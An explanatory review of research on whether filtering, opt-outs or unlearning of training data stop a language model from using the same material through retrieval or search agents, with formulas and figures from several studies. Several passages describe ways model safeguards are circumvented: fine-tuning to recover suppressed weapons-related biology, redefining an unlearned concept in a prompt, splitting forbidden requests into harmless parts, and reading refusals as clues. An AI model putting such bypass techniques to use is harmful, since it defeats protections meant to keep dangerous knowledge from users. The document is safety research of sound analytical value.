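# Whether removing data from training prevents a language model from using it through retrieval or tools

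## How a document can reach an answer through the weights or the context

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this by training on a very large collection of documents, most of them from the web. Developers sometimes leave out particular documents, such as texts on dangerous biology, someone's personal data, or books whose owners have not licensed them. But many chatbots now search the web or read a company's files while they answer, so a document left out of training can still reach the model when a user asks a question. How much the removal achieves therefore depends on the steps between the document and the answer.

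### What training changes and what retrieval changes

A model's *weights* are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine what it predicts. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models*, distinguish training from inference by this adjustment, called a gradient update. During inference, the model produces answers without any change to its weights.

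The *context* is all the text the model has before it while it answers: the instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved pages and the results of any tools. The two routes to an answer fit into one expression,

$$p(y \mid x, c; \theta)$$

the probability of an answer *y*, given a question *x*, retrieved text *c* and weights *θ*. *Removal from training*, which means keeping data out of the training set by filtering it out or never collecting it, changes *θ*. Retrieval changes *c*. A developer who drops a virology paper from the training set has altered *θ* for every question that anyone will ever ask the model, and has done nothing to the copy on the journal's website, which can become part of *c* tomorrow.

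*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's knowledge to include information in its parameters (weights), information in its inputs, and evidence available for retrieval. Under that definition, removing data from training removes knowledge from the parameters but not from the inputs or the retrievable evidence.

### Filtering, opting out and unlearning

Developers and website owners have several ways to keep a document from influencing the weights, and they act at different moments.

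*Filtering* removes data on a chosen subject or from a chosen source after collection and before training. A *filtered model* is one that a developer trains from scratch on the remaining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues scanned documents for listed keywords, in some runs had a classifier re-check the flagged ones, and trained new models on the rest. These models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the context.

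*Crawler opt-out* comes earlier, before a page is downloaded. A crawler is a program that downloads web pages in bulk, and a site's owner can list in a file named robots.txt which crawlers should stay away. OpenAI's documentation describes independent settings for two crawlers, GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search. An owner can block GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot, so that the site appears in search results while its pages stay out of training. In the notation above, blocking GPTBot is a request about *θ* only.

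*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not trained on certain data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can find a document inside the weights and delete it like a row from a database. The reference method, often called the "gold standard", is to train a new model from scratch without the data. Because that is so expensive, researchers have developed cheaper methods that try to approximate the result. The paper also distinguishes removal, which concerns the influence of data on the weights, from suppression, which concerns what the model outputs. For example, a filter that blocks certain answers suppresses them but leaves the weights unchanged.

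Even the gold standard carries no guarantee about outputs. A developer could delete every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training set, Bogen and colleagues point out, and the new model might still generate something that looks like Spiderman, because such models generalise beyond their examples. Shumailov and colleagues extend the worry to the context. Suppose a developer perfectly unlearns the concept of a tiger. The model still knows what cats are, and what "big" and "striped" mean, since it needs those for other purposes, and a user can define the tiger anew in a sentence. They call this "ununlearning" and write it as

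$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

where *M* is the original model, *M̂* the model after unlearning and *X̂* the forbidden material. With the right prompt, the second behaves like the first. This is an argument from worked cases, not an experiment, and how closely the two sides match in practice is an empirical matter.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

*Retrieval* means fetching text from a database or the web and placing it in the context. The text often comes from a *datastore*, a collection outside the weights that the model uses while it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its usual name and formalized it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their datastore was English Wikipedia as of December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

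The system starts with the query: a neural network turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Next comes ranking. Another network has already computed a vector for every passage, and the system scores each passage by the inner product of its vector with the question's (multiply the lists number by number, then add up) and keeps the *k* best, 5 or 10 in the experiments' training runs. Then it inserts a passage into the context by joining it to the question. Last, a language model reads the two together and writes the answer token by token. Since the system does not know which of the *k* passages is the right one, it averages over them:

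$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

Here *z* is a passage, *p*<sub>η</sub>(*z* | *x*) is the retriever's estimate that *z* is relevant, and the product is the probability that the language model, given *z*, generates the *N* tokens of the answer in order. Suppose the system keeps two passages with relevance 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives a particular answer with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The answer's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

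Only passages in the top *k* contribute to the sum, however informative the others are. A passage in the top *k* counts in the same way whether or not the language model was trained on it. The training data affect the sum only through *η* and *θ*, which determine how well the system ranks passages and reads them.

Lewis and colleagues showed how much changing the datastore alone can change a model's answers. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked one model who held each of them, first with the 2016 Wikipedia as its datastore and then with the 2018 edition. With the matching edition, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong edition, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. The test was small and covered easy facts with one question template, but the model was not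 retrained between runs, so only the context *c* changed.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions, the model still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. It presumably recalled some of these answers from its weights, but it may have inferred others from clues in the passages. This makes it hard to measure what a model has in its weights while retrieval is running.

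Min and colleagues use the separation between weights and context to handle copyrighted text. They propose training models only on permissively licensed text and keeping copyrighted text in a datastore that the model reads at inference. If an owner later asks for their text to be deleted, the developer can remove it from the datastore without retraining the model. The design is meant to let a model use text it never trained on, but this ability is a problem for a developer who filters dangerous material out of the training data, because the model can still use that material if it retrieves it.

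### Search agents

The system of Lewis and colleagues retrieves documents automatically for every question. A *search agent* is a model that writes its own search queries, opens pages and decides when to answer. Its context usually includes a description of the available tools. The model generates a request in an agreed format, such as a web search with certain keywords. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model then makes another request or answers. Each round adds to *c* without changing the weights.

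Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, traced these rounds of searching in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When the chatbots searched, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from 2 on Claude to 4 on Grok. Nearly all the queries were under about 15 words. Over successive rounds, they grew more specific about dates, places and names, and increasingly included words from pages found by earlier queries. This matters for a document removed from training because a model that lacks the technical name of something can find it on one page and search for it in the next round.

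Models differ widely in how often they search. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models, and GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The developer's instructions account for part of the difference. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, the number of prompts on which it searched dropped from 634 to 478. That is still more than three times the number for GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the difference lies in the models.

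The links under an answer are also not enough to tell whether a claim came from the weights or the context. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite, and more than 15% of claims matched no page and may have come from the weights.

### Four questions in one

The question whether removal from training prevents use therefore contains several others:

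1. Can the model recall the material from its weights?
2. Will it search for the material, and will the search find it?
3. Can it use what it finds?
4. Does reading a text have the same effects on a model as training on it?

A *closed-book test*, in which the model answers from its weights alone, measures recall. An *open-book test*, in which the experimenter places a passage containing the answer in the context, measures how well the model uses the passage, but not whether it can search for and find it. Testing searching, finding and use together requires a live search tool, which creates a risk of *search-time contamination*. The agent may find the test's questions or answers on the web during the test, and its score is then little evidence of anything else.

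Question 4 differs somewhat from the others because it concerns a document's wider effects on the model rather than whether one answer is right. Training on a text changes weights that the model uses for every later answer, on any subject, whereas a text in the context can affect only the answers given while it is there. A model might therefore answer questions about a document equally well by either route, even though the document's other effects on the model differ.

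For questions 1 to 3 a small formula shows how the steps combine. Let *r* be the probability that the model recalls the material, *s* that it searches when it does not, *f* that the search finds the material, and *u* that the model uses it correctly. Then

$$P(\text{use}) = r + (1 - r) \times s \times f \times u$$

In an invented example, *f* = 0.8, *u* = 0.9, and removal from training lowers recall from 0.60 to 0.05.

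| Probability of searching (*s*) | P(use) before removal | P(use) after removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search tool) | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.550 |
| 0.5 | 0.744 | 0.392 | 0.352 |
| 1 (always searches) | 0.888 | 0.734 | 0.154 |

The same fall in *r* reduces use of the document less as searching becomes more likely. In general, the reduction equals the fall in *r* multiplied by (1 − *sfu*), so even a removal that brought *r* to zero would leave use at *sfu*. The bottom row is realistic, since Search-R1, an agent trained by rewarding correct final answers, searched on every query in the tests that *AdaSearch* (2025) reports.

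The formula treats the steps as independent, which may well be false, because whether a model searches seems to depend on what it can recall. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave commercial models 200 questions with widely known answers and 200 about news from November 2025, which was after the models' training data ended, as far as the researchers could tell. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 1% of the familiar questions and 90–92% of the unfamiliar ones. If removing data from training makes a familiar question unfamiliar, it also makes the model more likely to search for the answer.

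For example, if *f*, *u* and *r* keep their invented values and a model searches on 1% of the questions it can answer from memory and 90% of those it cannot, it searches on about 37% of all questions before the removal. An analyst who used that logged rate as *s* in the formula would predict that use falls to 0.30 after the removal. Use would actually fall only to 0.67, because the model would then search on most questions.

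Real models may not always search when they lack the answer. In the same study, Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions and often chose "not enough information" without trying its search tool. Search rates also depended on how a question was worded. When a news question contained no hint of a date, GPT-5 mini searched 82% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 77%, compared with 98–99% when there was a hint. Questions about material that a developer has filtered out may also lack such a hint, since that material need not be recent. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not test filtered models.

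The last factor, *u*, is already less than 1. Across nine models in *KScope* (2025), a supporting passage made consistently correct answers considerably more common, but it sometimes led a model to guess at random. *u* may also depend on training. *Task Matters* (2025) notes that even when a task calls for answering only from a given text, the model can use its own knowledge indirectly, in reasoning about the text. If a filter removes the background along with the document, *u* could fall as well as *r*, and removal would achieve more than the table suggests.

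## What removing data takes out of the weights

Removing data from training most directly affects *r*, the probability that a model recalls the material from its weights. How far *r* falls depends on how well the developer's filter finds the material and how much of the same content appears in documents the filter isn't meant to remove.

### How a filter selects documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove a subject, biology relevant to biological weapons, rather than a known list of documents. Their examples of it were 24,453 scientific papers that experts had collected for an earlier benchmark. The training data came mostly from an English-language web collection of about 410 million documents, too many for people to read, so the filter had to generalise from the examples.

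The filtering starts with a keyword list. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers, then check that each term pointed to the subject by itself. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program searched every training document for these terms and flagged any document with at least two. About 92% of the documents had fewer and stayed in the training set without further checks.

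A classifier can then re-check the flagged documents and keep those that contain the listed words for innocent reasons. The classifier is a small language model that reads a document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk belongs to the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, including some papers that another model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, since the knowledge can appear on the web in many forms. They chose a strict cut-off, removing a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105, or about 1%. With a cut-off of 50%, the two steps together would have removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main training phase.

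The strong filter removes every document that the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. In the main phase, this removed 8.42% of the documents, or roughly 35 million. The weak filter also uses only keywords in the main phase, and adds the classifier in a short final phase, where the data include more academic text.

Much of what the keyword list flags is harmless. In a test on labelled documents, only 44% of the flagged ones belonged to the target subject. The list caught 98% of the documents that did belong, but this figure mainly shows that it catches scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The only web pages in the test set were ones the list had already flagged, so the test could not measure how many relevant web pages it misses.

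The last step was to train new models from scratch on the remaining text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in the main phase and 50 billion in the final one. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so a little of the remaining text had to be repeated. Filtering added only 0.83% to the computation, even with the classifier running in both phases.

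### What the filtered models could still answer

O'Brien and colleagues tested recall with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can beat random guessing without knowing the biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% rather than 25%. Three other language models, shown only the answer choices, all picked the right one for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The researchers discarded those questions and kept the remaining 868 as a more robust test.

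They also built a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. It receives the question alone, and the experimenter computes how probable it finds each candidate answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, \dots, a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_{1:i-1})$$

Here *a* is a candidate answer and |*a*| is its length. The formula divides by |*a*| so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The expression contains no retrieved text *c*, so this is a closed-book test.

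| Model | Biology, choices hidden | Biology, choices shown | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 36.3% | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 24.4% | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 26.8% | 34.0% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing on the biology questions | 25% | 25% | – |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when the choices were hidden, but it scored ten points above chance when they were shown. Some questions may still be guessable, since the researchers discarded only those that all three of the other models had guessed. The model may also be able to rule out some wrong answers with general biology that the filter left in place. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. When the researchers gave the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model extra practice on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents,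 both improved by about two points and the gap between them remained.

General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the average score across the four tests by half a point, and the weak filter raised it by almost two. The strongly filtered model lost 1.7 points on MMLU, the only broad academic exam of the four, but MMLU includes biology, where some loss is expected.

The unfiltered model also did poorly on the subject. It scored only 11 points above chance with the answer choices hidden, so even a complete loss of the knowledge would have lowered its score by at most 11 points. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original benchmark, and none of the models had the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. These results don't show whether the same filter would bring a much larger model's score down to chance.

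### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

A model may score low even though its weights still contain the knowledge, because later training can suppress the answers. A little more training can then bring them back, so researchers check for suppression by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the collection of weapons-related papers in two passes, which took about 10,000 steps (weight updates) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted recovering the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps had undone most earlier safeguards.

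*Circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text, lowered the biology scores about as much as filtering did. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, even though the articles taught nothing about the subject. The filtered models' scores did not change. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights, and that the filtered models had much less of it to recover.

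Such an attack takes little computation, about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Good data are harder to get. The benchmark's datasets and questions reportedly cost over $200,000. However, someone who already has the papers does not need to retrain a filtered model, because it can use a passage in its context.

Filtering may work less well on tendencies than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They hypothesize, but did not directly test, that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text.

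### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or drop each document whole. If an article about greenhouse farming mentions food poisoning once, the filter either loses everything the article says about farming or lets the medical sentence through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with the aim of removing medicine while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology.

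Labelling the tokens is the hard part. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that tend to respond to particular themes. They picked out 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation so that it covered whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". Running this on the full training set would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token because the meaning of a word like "virus" depends on whether the context is medicine or computing.

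They then compared two ways of filtering the medical tokens. *Loss masking* leaves the tokens in the text, so the model can still read them as context, but training does not reward it for predicting them. *Removal* also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford compared how well filtered and unfiltered models predict medical text. The *loss* is a number that is higher the worse the predictions are. They divided the computation spent on the filtered model by the computation with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss *L*:

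$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)}$$

A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

If the amount of training data grew in proportion to model size, as is standard for this kind of training, the largest model took only about 900 times the computation of the smallest. The matching unfiltered model would then be smaller than any in that range, so the exact figure of 7,000 would be uncertain, as it would rely on extending a trend line beyond the models tested.

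The gap between the two kinds of filtering was narrower on medical exams. Models scored near chance on two sets of exam questions after either kind, though token filtering left them weaker on one set. The difference was clearer when the models wrote answers to common health questions. Models trained with token filtering could repeat medical words from the question but almost always misused them, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores dropped slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

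Resistance to retraining also depended on the removal method. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much text as a model that had gone through a leading unlearning method, while the loss-masked model needed 3 times as much and the token-removal model 13 times as much. The figure for document filtering is far below the more than tenfold advantage over existing safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues report. The two teams removed different subjects and tested recovery differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they are a reason to doubt that filtering always produces strong resistance.

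The filtered models' weights retained some information about the removed subject. A simple classifier reading these models' internal activity separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one reading an unfiltered model's, but it had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to distinguish text that resembled their training data from text that didn't. If so, a search agent built on a filtered model might still have a signal that a question lies outside what it learned, and could search more often as a result.

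### Missed text and mixed subjects

Every filter makes mistakes, and Rathi and Radford measured their effect by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. When the classifier was good, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, but the model then performs somewhat worse at everything.

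Text correctly labelled as one subject can still teach another. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. They labelled each article with the single topic that Wikipedia's own classifier rated highest. For one model, they removed only the biology articles, which held 3.7% of the tokens. For another, they also removed the articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. At the same level of general ability, the second model was worse at predicting biology text.

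The extra articles had therefore been helping the first model with biology although none was labelled as biology, since an article about a disease has to say something about the organism that causes it. Part of the difference may also come from shared vocabulary and background, because the experiment measured how well the models predicted text, not their knowledge of particular facts. The difference was modest. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned both models on an equal mix of biology and other text, the first needed 85 million tokens of biology to regain the unfiltered model's level and the second needed 92 million, compared with 13 million for a model treated with unlearning.

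A developer who keeps widening the filter to catch the last traces of a subject also ends up removing knowledge of related subjects. Removing only the biology articles already made the model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and removing those subjects' own articles made it much worse at them.

Shilov and colleagues instead train the model on everything, but allow articles labelled biology to change only a small reserved set of weights, which they set to zero when training ends. Biology text that the classifier missed tends to change the same weights, because they already handle the subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, this method removed more biology knowledge than either filter at any given level of general ability, and used about 5% more computation.

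Another experiment used a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to remove. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was left unlabeled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as if it had trained normally on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. With an ordinary filter, the model would have trained normally on all 144 million, and in the experiments even a small share of missed text restored much of the language. The models were tiny by current standards, so this is a proof of concept.

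A model can also learn from very short passages scattered across its training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but some of them contained a few words of French, and Rathi and Radford recount that the model learned some basic French. A document filter could have prevented this only by discarding many pages that were almost entirely English.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models make these leaks worse. Across the sizes that Rathi and Radford trained, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse if very large models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning (the deliberate planting of harmful training text) in which the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If ordinary missed documents behave the same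 way, a larger training set needs a more accurate filter. But ordinary documents, such as a stray encyclopedia paragraph, may have less influence because they aren't designed to affect a model.

### Copies, quotations and predictable text

A developer who wants to remove a particular text has a different problem, because the web is full of copies. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. It did so for 151,598 of these 50-token sequences. They deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

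The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. Results were similar for models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. When the researchers deleted every passage that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence, the share fell to about 1%.

Liu and colleagues searched the remaining training data for a random selection of the surviving sequences and found a near-copy of every one, so the model had not reinvented these texts. One sequence was the famous sentence of the American Declaration of Independence with the words "(and women)" added. Deleting that exact wording leaves the many other copies of the sentence in the training data. After the strictest deletion, most of what survived was text that anyone could continue, such as a list of months or a table of bulk discounts.

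The 40% is a share of sequences that the first model had already memorised, and models mostly memorise text that appears many times. The result would probably be different for a document that exists in only one place. Even after retraining from scratch, the "gold standard" of unlearning, the model could recite tens of thousands of sequences. Developers checking their work therefore can't treat a model's recitation of a passage as proof that the exact passage was in its training data.

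Damaged copies of a text can also be enough for a model to learn it. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, and fine-tuned existing models on them. Even with about half of the tokens in each version replaced at random, a model with 500 million parameters learned to reproduce one of the originals exactly, because different versions preserved different words. The researchers corrupted these texts deliberately, but bad transcriptions and partial quotations damage text in similar ways, and an exact-match filter will miss them.

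### What changes when publishers opt out

Crawler opt-outs remove data by source, regardless of topic. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what a model loses when its developer respects these opt-outs. They took a large collection of educational web pages and dropped every site that, as of January 2025, blocked any of a list of AI crawlers. This cut 8% of the tokens. They applied the January 2025 settings even to older pages, because a crawler follows a site's settings only as they stand when it visits, and a collection can still hold pages from sites that have since blocked crawlers.

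Fan and colleagues then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the opted-out pages. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without those pages averaged 42.8%, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. Removing another 1,158 news sites, about 4% of the tokens, left the average at 42.6%. It also did not lower scores on political claims or on facts that change over time, where the loss of news should have shown. They did find weaker results on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements designed to mislead a model.

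They attribute the missing effect to other sites repeating what the publishers print. They searched for documents that shared at least 50 consecutive units of text with pages from the *New York Times* website. These made up 0.354% of the original collection and 0.267% of the filtered one. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles. An exact-match search finds only copied wording, so it doesn't count other pages that reported the same events in different words.

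Biomedicine was the exception. The researchers took a model trained without the opted-out pages and added back the pages of major medical sites near the end of training. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, this raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. After only 100 billion tokens, there was no consistent gain. The improvements are small, and adding unrelated pages moved the same scores by up to about one point. But medicine was the only field whose tests improved together, which fits the idea that fewer sites repeat specialist medical content.

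The opt-outs made only a modest difference for the publishers. When Fan and colleagues gave the models the openings of *New York Times* articles, the longest exact match with the original was on average 8% shorter for the model trained without the opted-out data. That model correctly answered 27.5% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the articles' contents, compared with 28.9% for the other model. Chance could easily produce a difference of 14 questions in 1,000, though Fan and colleagues interpret it as a loss of specific knowledge.

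The biology filter from O'Brien and colleagues removed text on the subject from any source where their keywords could find it, and recall fell to chance on the harder test. An opt-out removes only one publisher's pages and leaves other accounts of the same facts in the training data, so *r* for those facts may barely change.

### Retrieved text in later training

A filter covers only the data it runs on, and training often continues on other data after the first large dataset. O'Brien and colleagues had to filter both phases of their training separately. When they later trained their models on multiple-choice questions, they ran the keyword list over those too, in case they reintroduced the subject.

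A chatbot's search tool can give removed data another way into the weights. Suppose a filtered model finds a removed document on the web, and the search record contains both the page and the model's answer. If the developer trains the next model on that record, the document's content can move from the context *c* into the weights *θ* without passing through the original filter.

The developer could keep the record and apply loss masking to the retrieved page, but the model would still train on the answer, which may restate the page in new words. Masking was also less effective than removal in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Models that received medical tokens as input but weren't trained to predict them needed much less text to relearn medicine than models trained with those tokens removed.

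Text that other models write can carry removed content in the same way. If a developer trains a filtered model on answers from an unfiltered one, the filtered model can learn the subject without seeing any of the original documents. O'Brien and colleagues found a related effect by accident. To make their filtered models know even less about the subject, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the weapons-related papers with false information and trained the models on the results. Scores on the biology test often rose instead, which partly undid the measured effect of removing the papers. The researchers suspect that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, rather than teaching them correct facts.

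None of these experiments used a model trained on real chat logs or search records, so they do not show how much removed content returns by this route. The amount depends on which conversations a developer keeps for training and whether the developer reapplies the filter to the retrieved pages and the answers based on them.

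## Whether a model can use a removed document placed in its context

Filtering can reduce a model's recall of a subject to chance, but someone may then give the model the missing document. The outcome then depends on *u*, the probability that the model correctly uses text it has found. The simplest way to study *u* is to skip the search and place the text directly in the context.

### Rebuilding a removed concept

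With their tiger example, Shumailov and colleagues also explain why removing more knowledge wouldn't solve the problem. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest facts a model has, and theorems, which are concepts it can build from them. In their example the axioms are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops, and they define three concepts:

- cat = ear, eye and tail
- tiger = cat, big and striped
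- zebra = big, striped and gallops

After a developer removes the concept of a tiger from a model, a user can restore it by writing in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat. The model can then conclude that tigers have tails, although the user never mentioned tails. The developer could also remove the concepts "big" and "striped", but then the model couldn't reason about zebras, which the developer wants to allow.

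They make the same point about explosives. A developer might delete every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, but the model would still need to know chemistry to help with school essays. If a user describes a bomb by another name, the model may be able to work out the rest from the chemistry it learned.

If one sentence in the prompt lets even a model that never trained on tigers reason about them, a better unlearning method won't prevent this. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also keep filtering prompts and answers, because any new prompt can reintroduce the concept. They expect these filters to have limits too, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

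A developer could instead teach the model explicitly that a subject is off limits. But the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a user might get around the ban by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. Also, if a model explains one chemical recipe but refuses to explain another, a malicious user can learn from the refusal which recipe to look for.

All of this concerns control over what a model does. Shumailov and colleagues set aside the original purpose of unlearning, which was to protect privacy by removing a person's data from the model. Someone who wants only that removal may be satisfied even if the model can still read a web page about them.

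Shumailov and colleagues' argument is untested and relies on an example that suits it. They define a tiger entirely by its parts, so one sentence restores the whole concept. Much of science can't be restored from definitions. For example, a drug's definition doesn't let a reader work out which dose succeeded in a particular trial, so a user would have to supply the result itself. Shumailov and colleagues allow for this when they note that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description alone.

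With retrieval, the model doesn't have to derive the missing fact from a definition, because it can read the fact in the retrieved paper's results. Researchers can test whether a filtered model is able to do that.

### The same questions with and without the abstract

O'Brien and colleagues ran such a test on the models they had trained from scratch without weapons-related biology. They took 1,000 abstracts from the expert-collected papers that had served as examples for their filter, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had to meet three conditions:

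1. It had a single correct answer that an expert would know without seeing the abstract.
2. A non-expert would find it hard without the abstract.
3. A non-expert would find it trivial with the abstract.

The researchers asked the questions closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

The filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book questions, but almost as high as the unfiltered model on the open-book version. Filtering had removed nearly all of the model's ability to recall these facts but very little of its ability to find them in a text.

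A small gap remained on the open-book questions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may do best when it combines what is in its weights with what is in its context. The formula for *P*(use) shows that such a gap could appear even if the two models read equally well. Placing the abstract in the prompt sets the probabilities of searching and finding to 1, which leaves

$$P(\text{use}) = r + (1 - r) \times u$$

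With the invented values from before, *u* is 0.9 and filtering lowers recall *r* from 0.60 to 0.05, so use falls from 0.96 to 0.905. The unfiltered model scores slightly higher because it can sometimes recall an answer that it failed to find in the abstract. The open-book scores alone therefore can't show whether filtering made the model slightly worse at reading.

The models differed only in their training data, so the filter probably caused the difference in their closed-book scores. Within each model, only the prompt changed between the two versions of the test.

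The questions measure something much narrower. The third condition guarantees that someone with no training in biology could answer them by reading a single paragraph. Claude also wrote them from the abstracts, so the correct choice probably shares words with the text. A model might therefore answer correctly by picking the option that most resembles the abstract, without understanding any of the biology.

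The test was also easier than a real search. O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book version to retrieval-augmented generation with perfect retrieval, where no passage is noisy, misleading or in conflict with another. The test didn't require a model to follow a laboratory procedure, combine several papers or notice a mistake in one, so a model could score perfectly and still be of little help to someone doing the work.

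But these were small models with no chatbot training, and larger models with that training would probably read abstracts at least as well. So the result is good evidence that removing a subject from training doesn't stop a model from extracting a plainly stated fact about it.

Other ways of removing a subject during training probably have the same weakness. Shilov and colleagues expect models made with their reserved-weights method to use dangerous information placed in the context, as filtered models do, though they didn't test this.

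### A person with the same search tool

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the failure may matter less than it seems, because if a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, and the model is likely to add little.

This is persuasive for the kind of question in their test. By design, a non-expert who has the abstract can answer these questions, so a model that answers from the abstract gives that person almost nothing new. Filtering fails in the open-book test, but the failure does little harm there.

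The argument is weaker when finding or understanding the text is the hard part. Someone who doesn't know the technical term for something may never find the right paper, but Amani and colleagues observed search agents picking up terms from one page and using them in later queries. A model can also read far more pages than a person would, translate them, explain the jargon and answer follow-up questions. A test that uses single abstracts doesn't measure any of this help.

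Filtering could still reduce that help. An unfiltered model might use its training to detect an error in a web page or supply a missing step, while a filtered model might not. To measure this, researchers would have to compare people who have only a search tool with people who also have a filtered model and people who also have an unfiltered one. The open-book test had no human participants, so it can't measure how much a filtered model adds to what a person could do alone.

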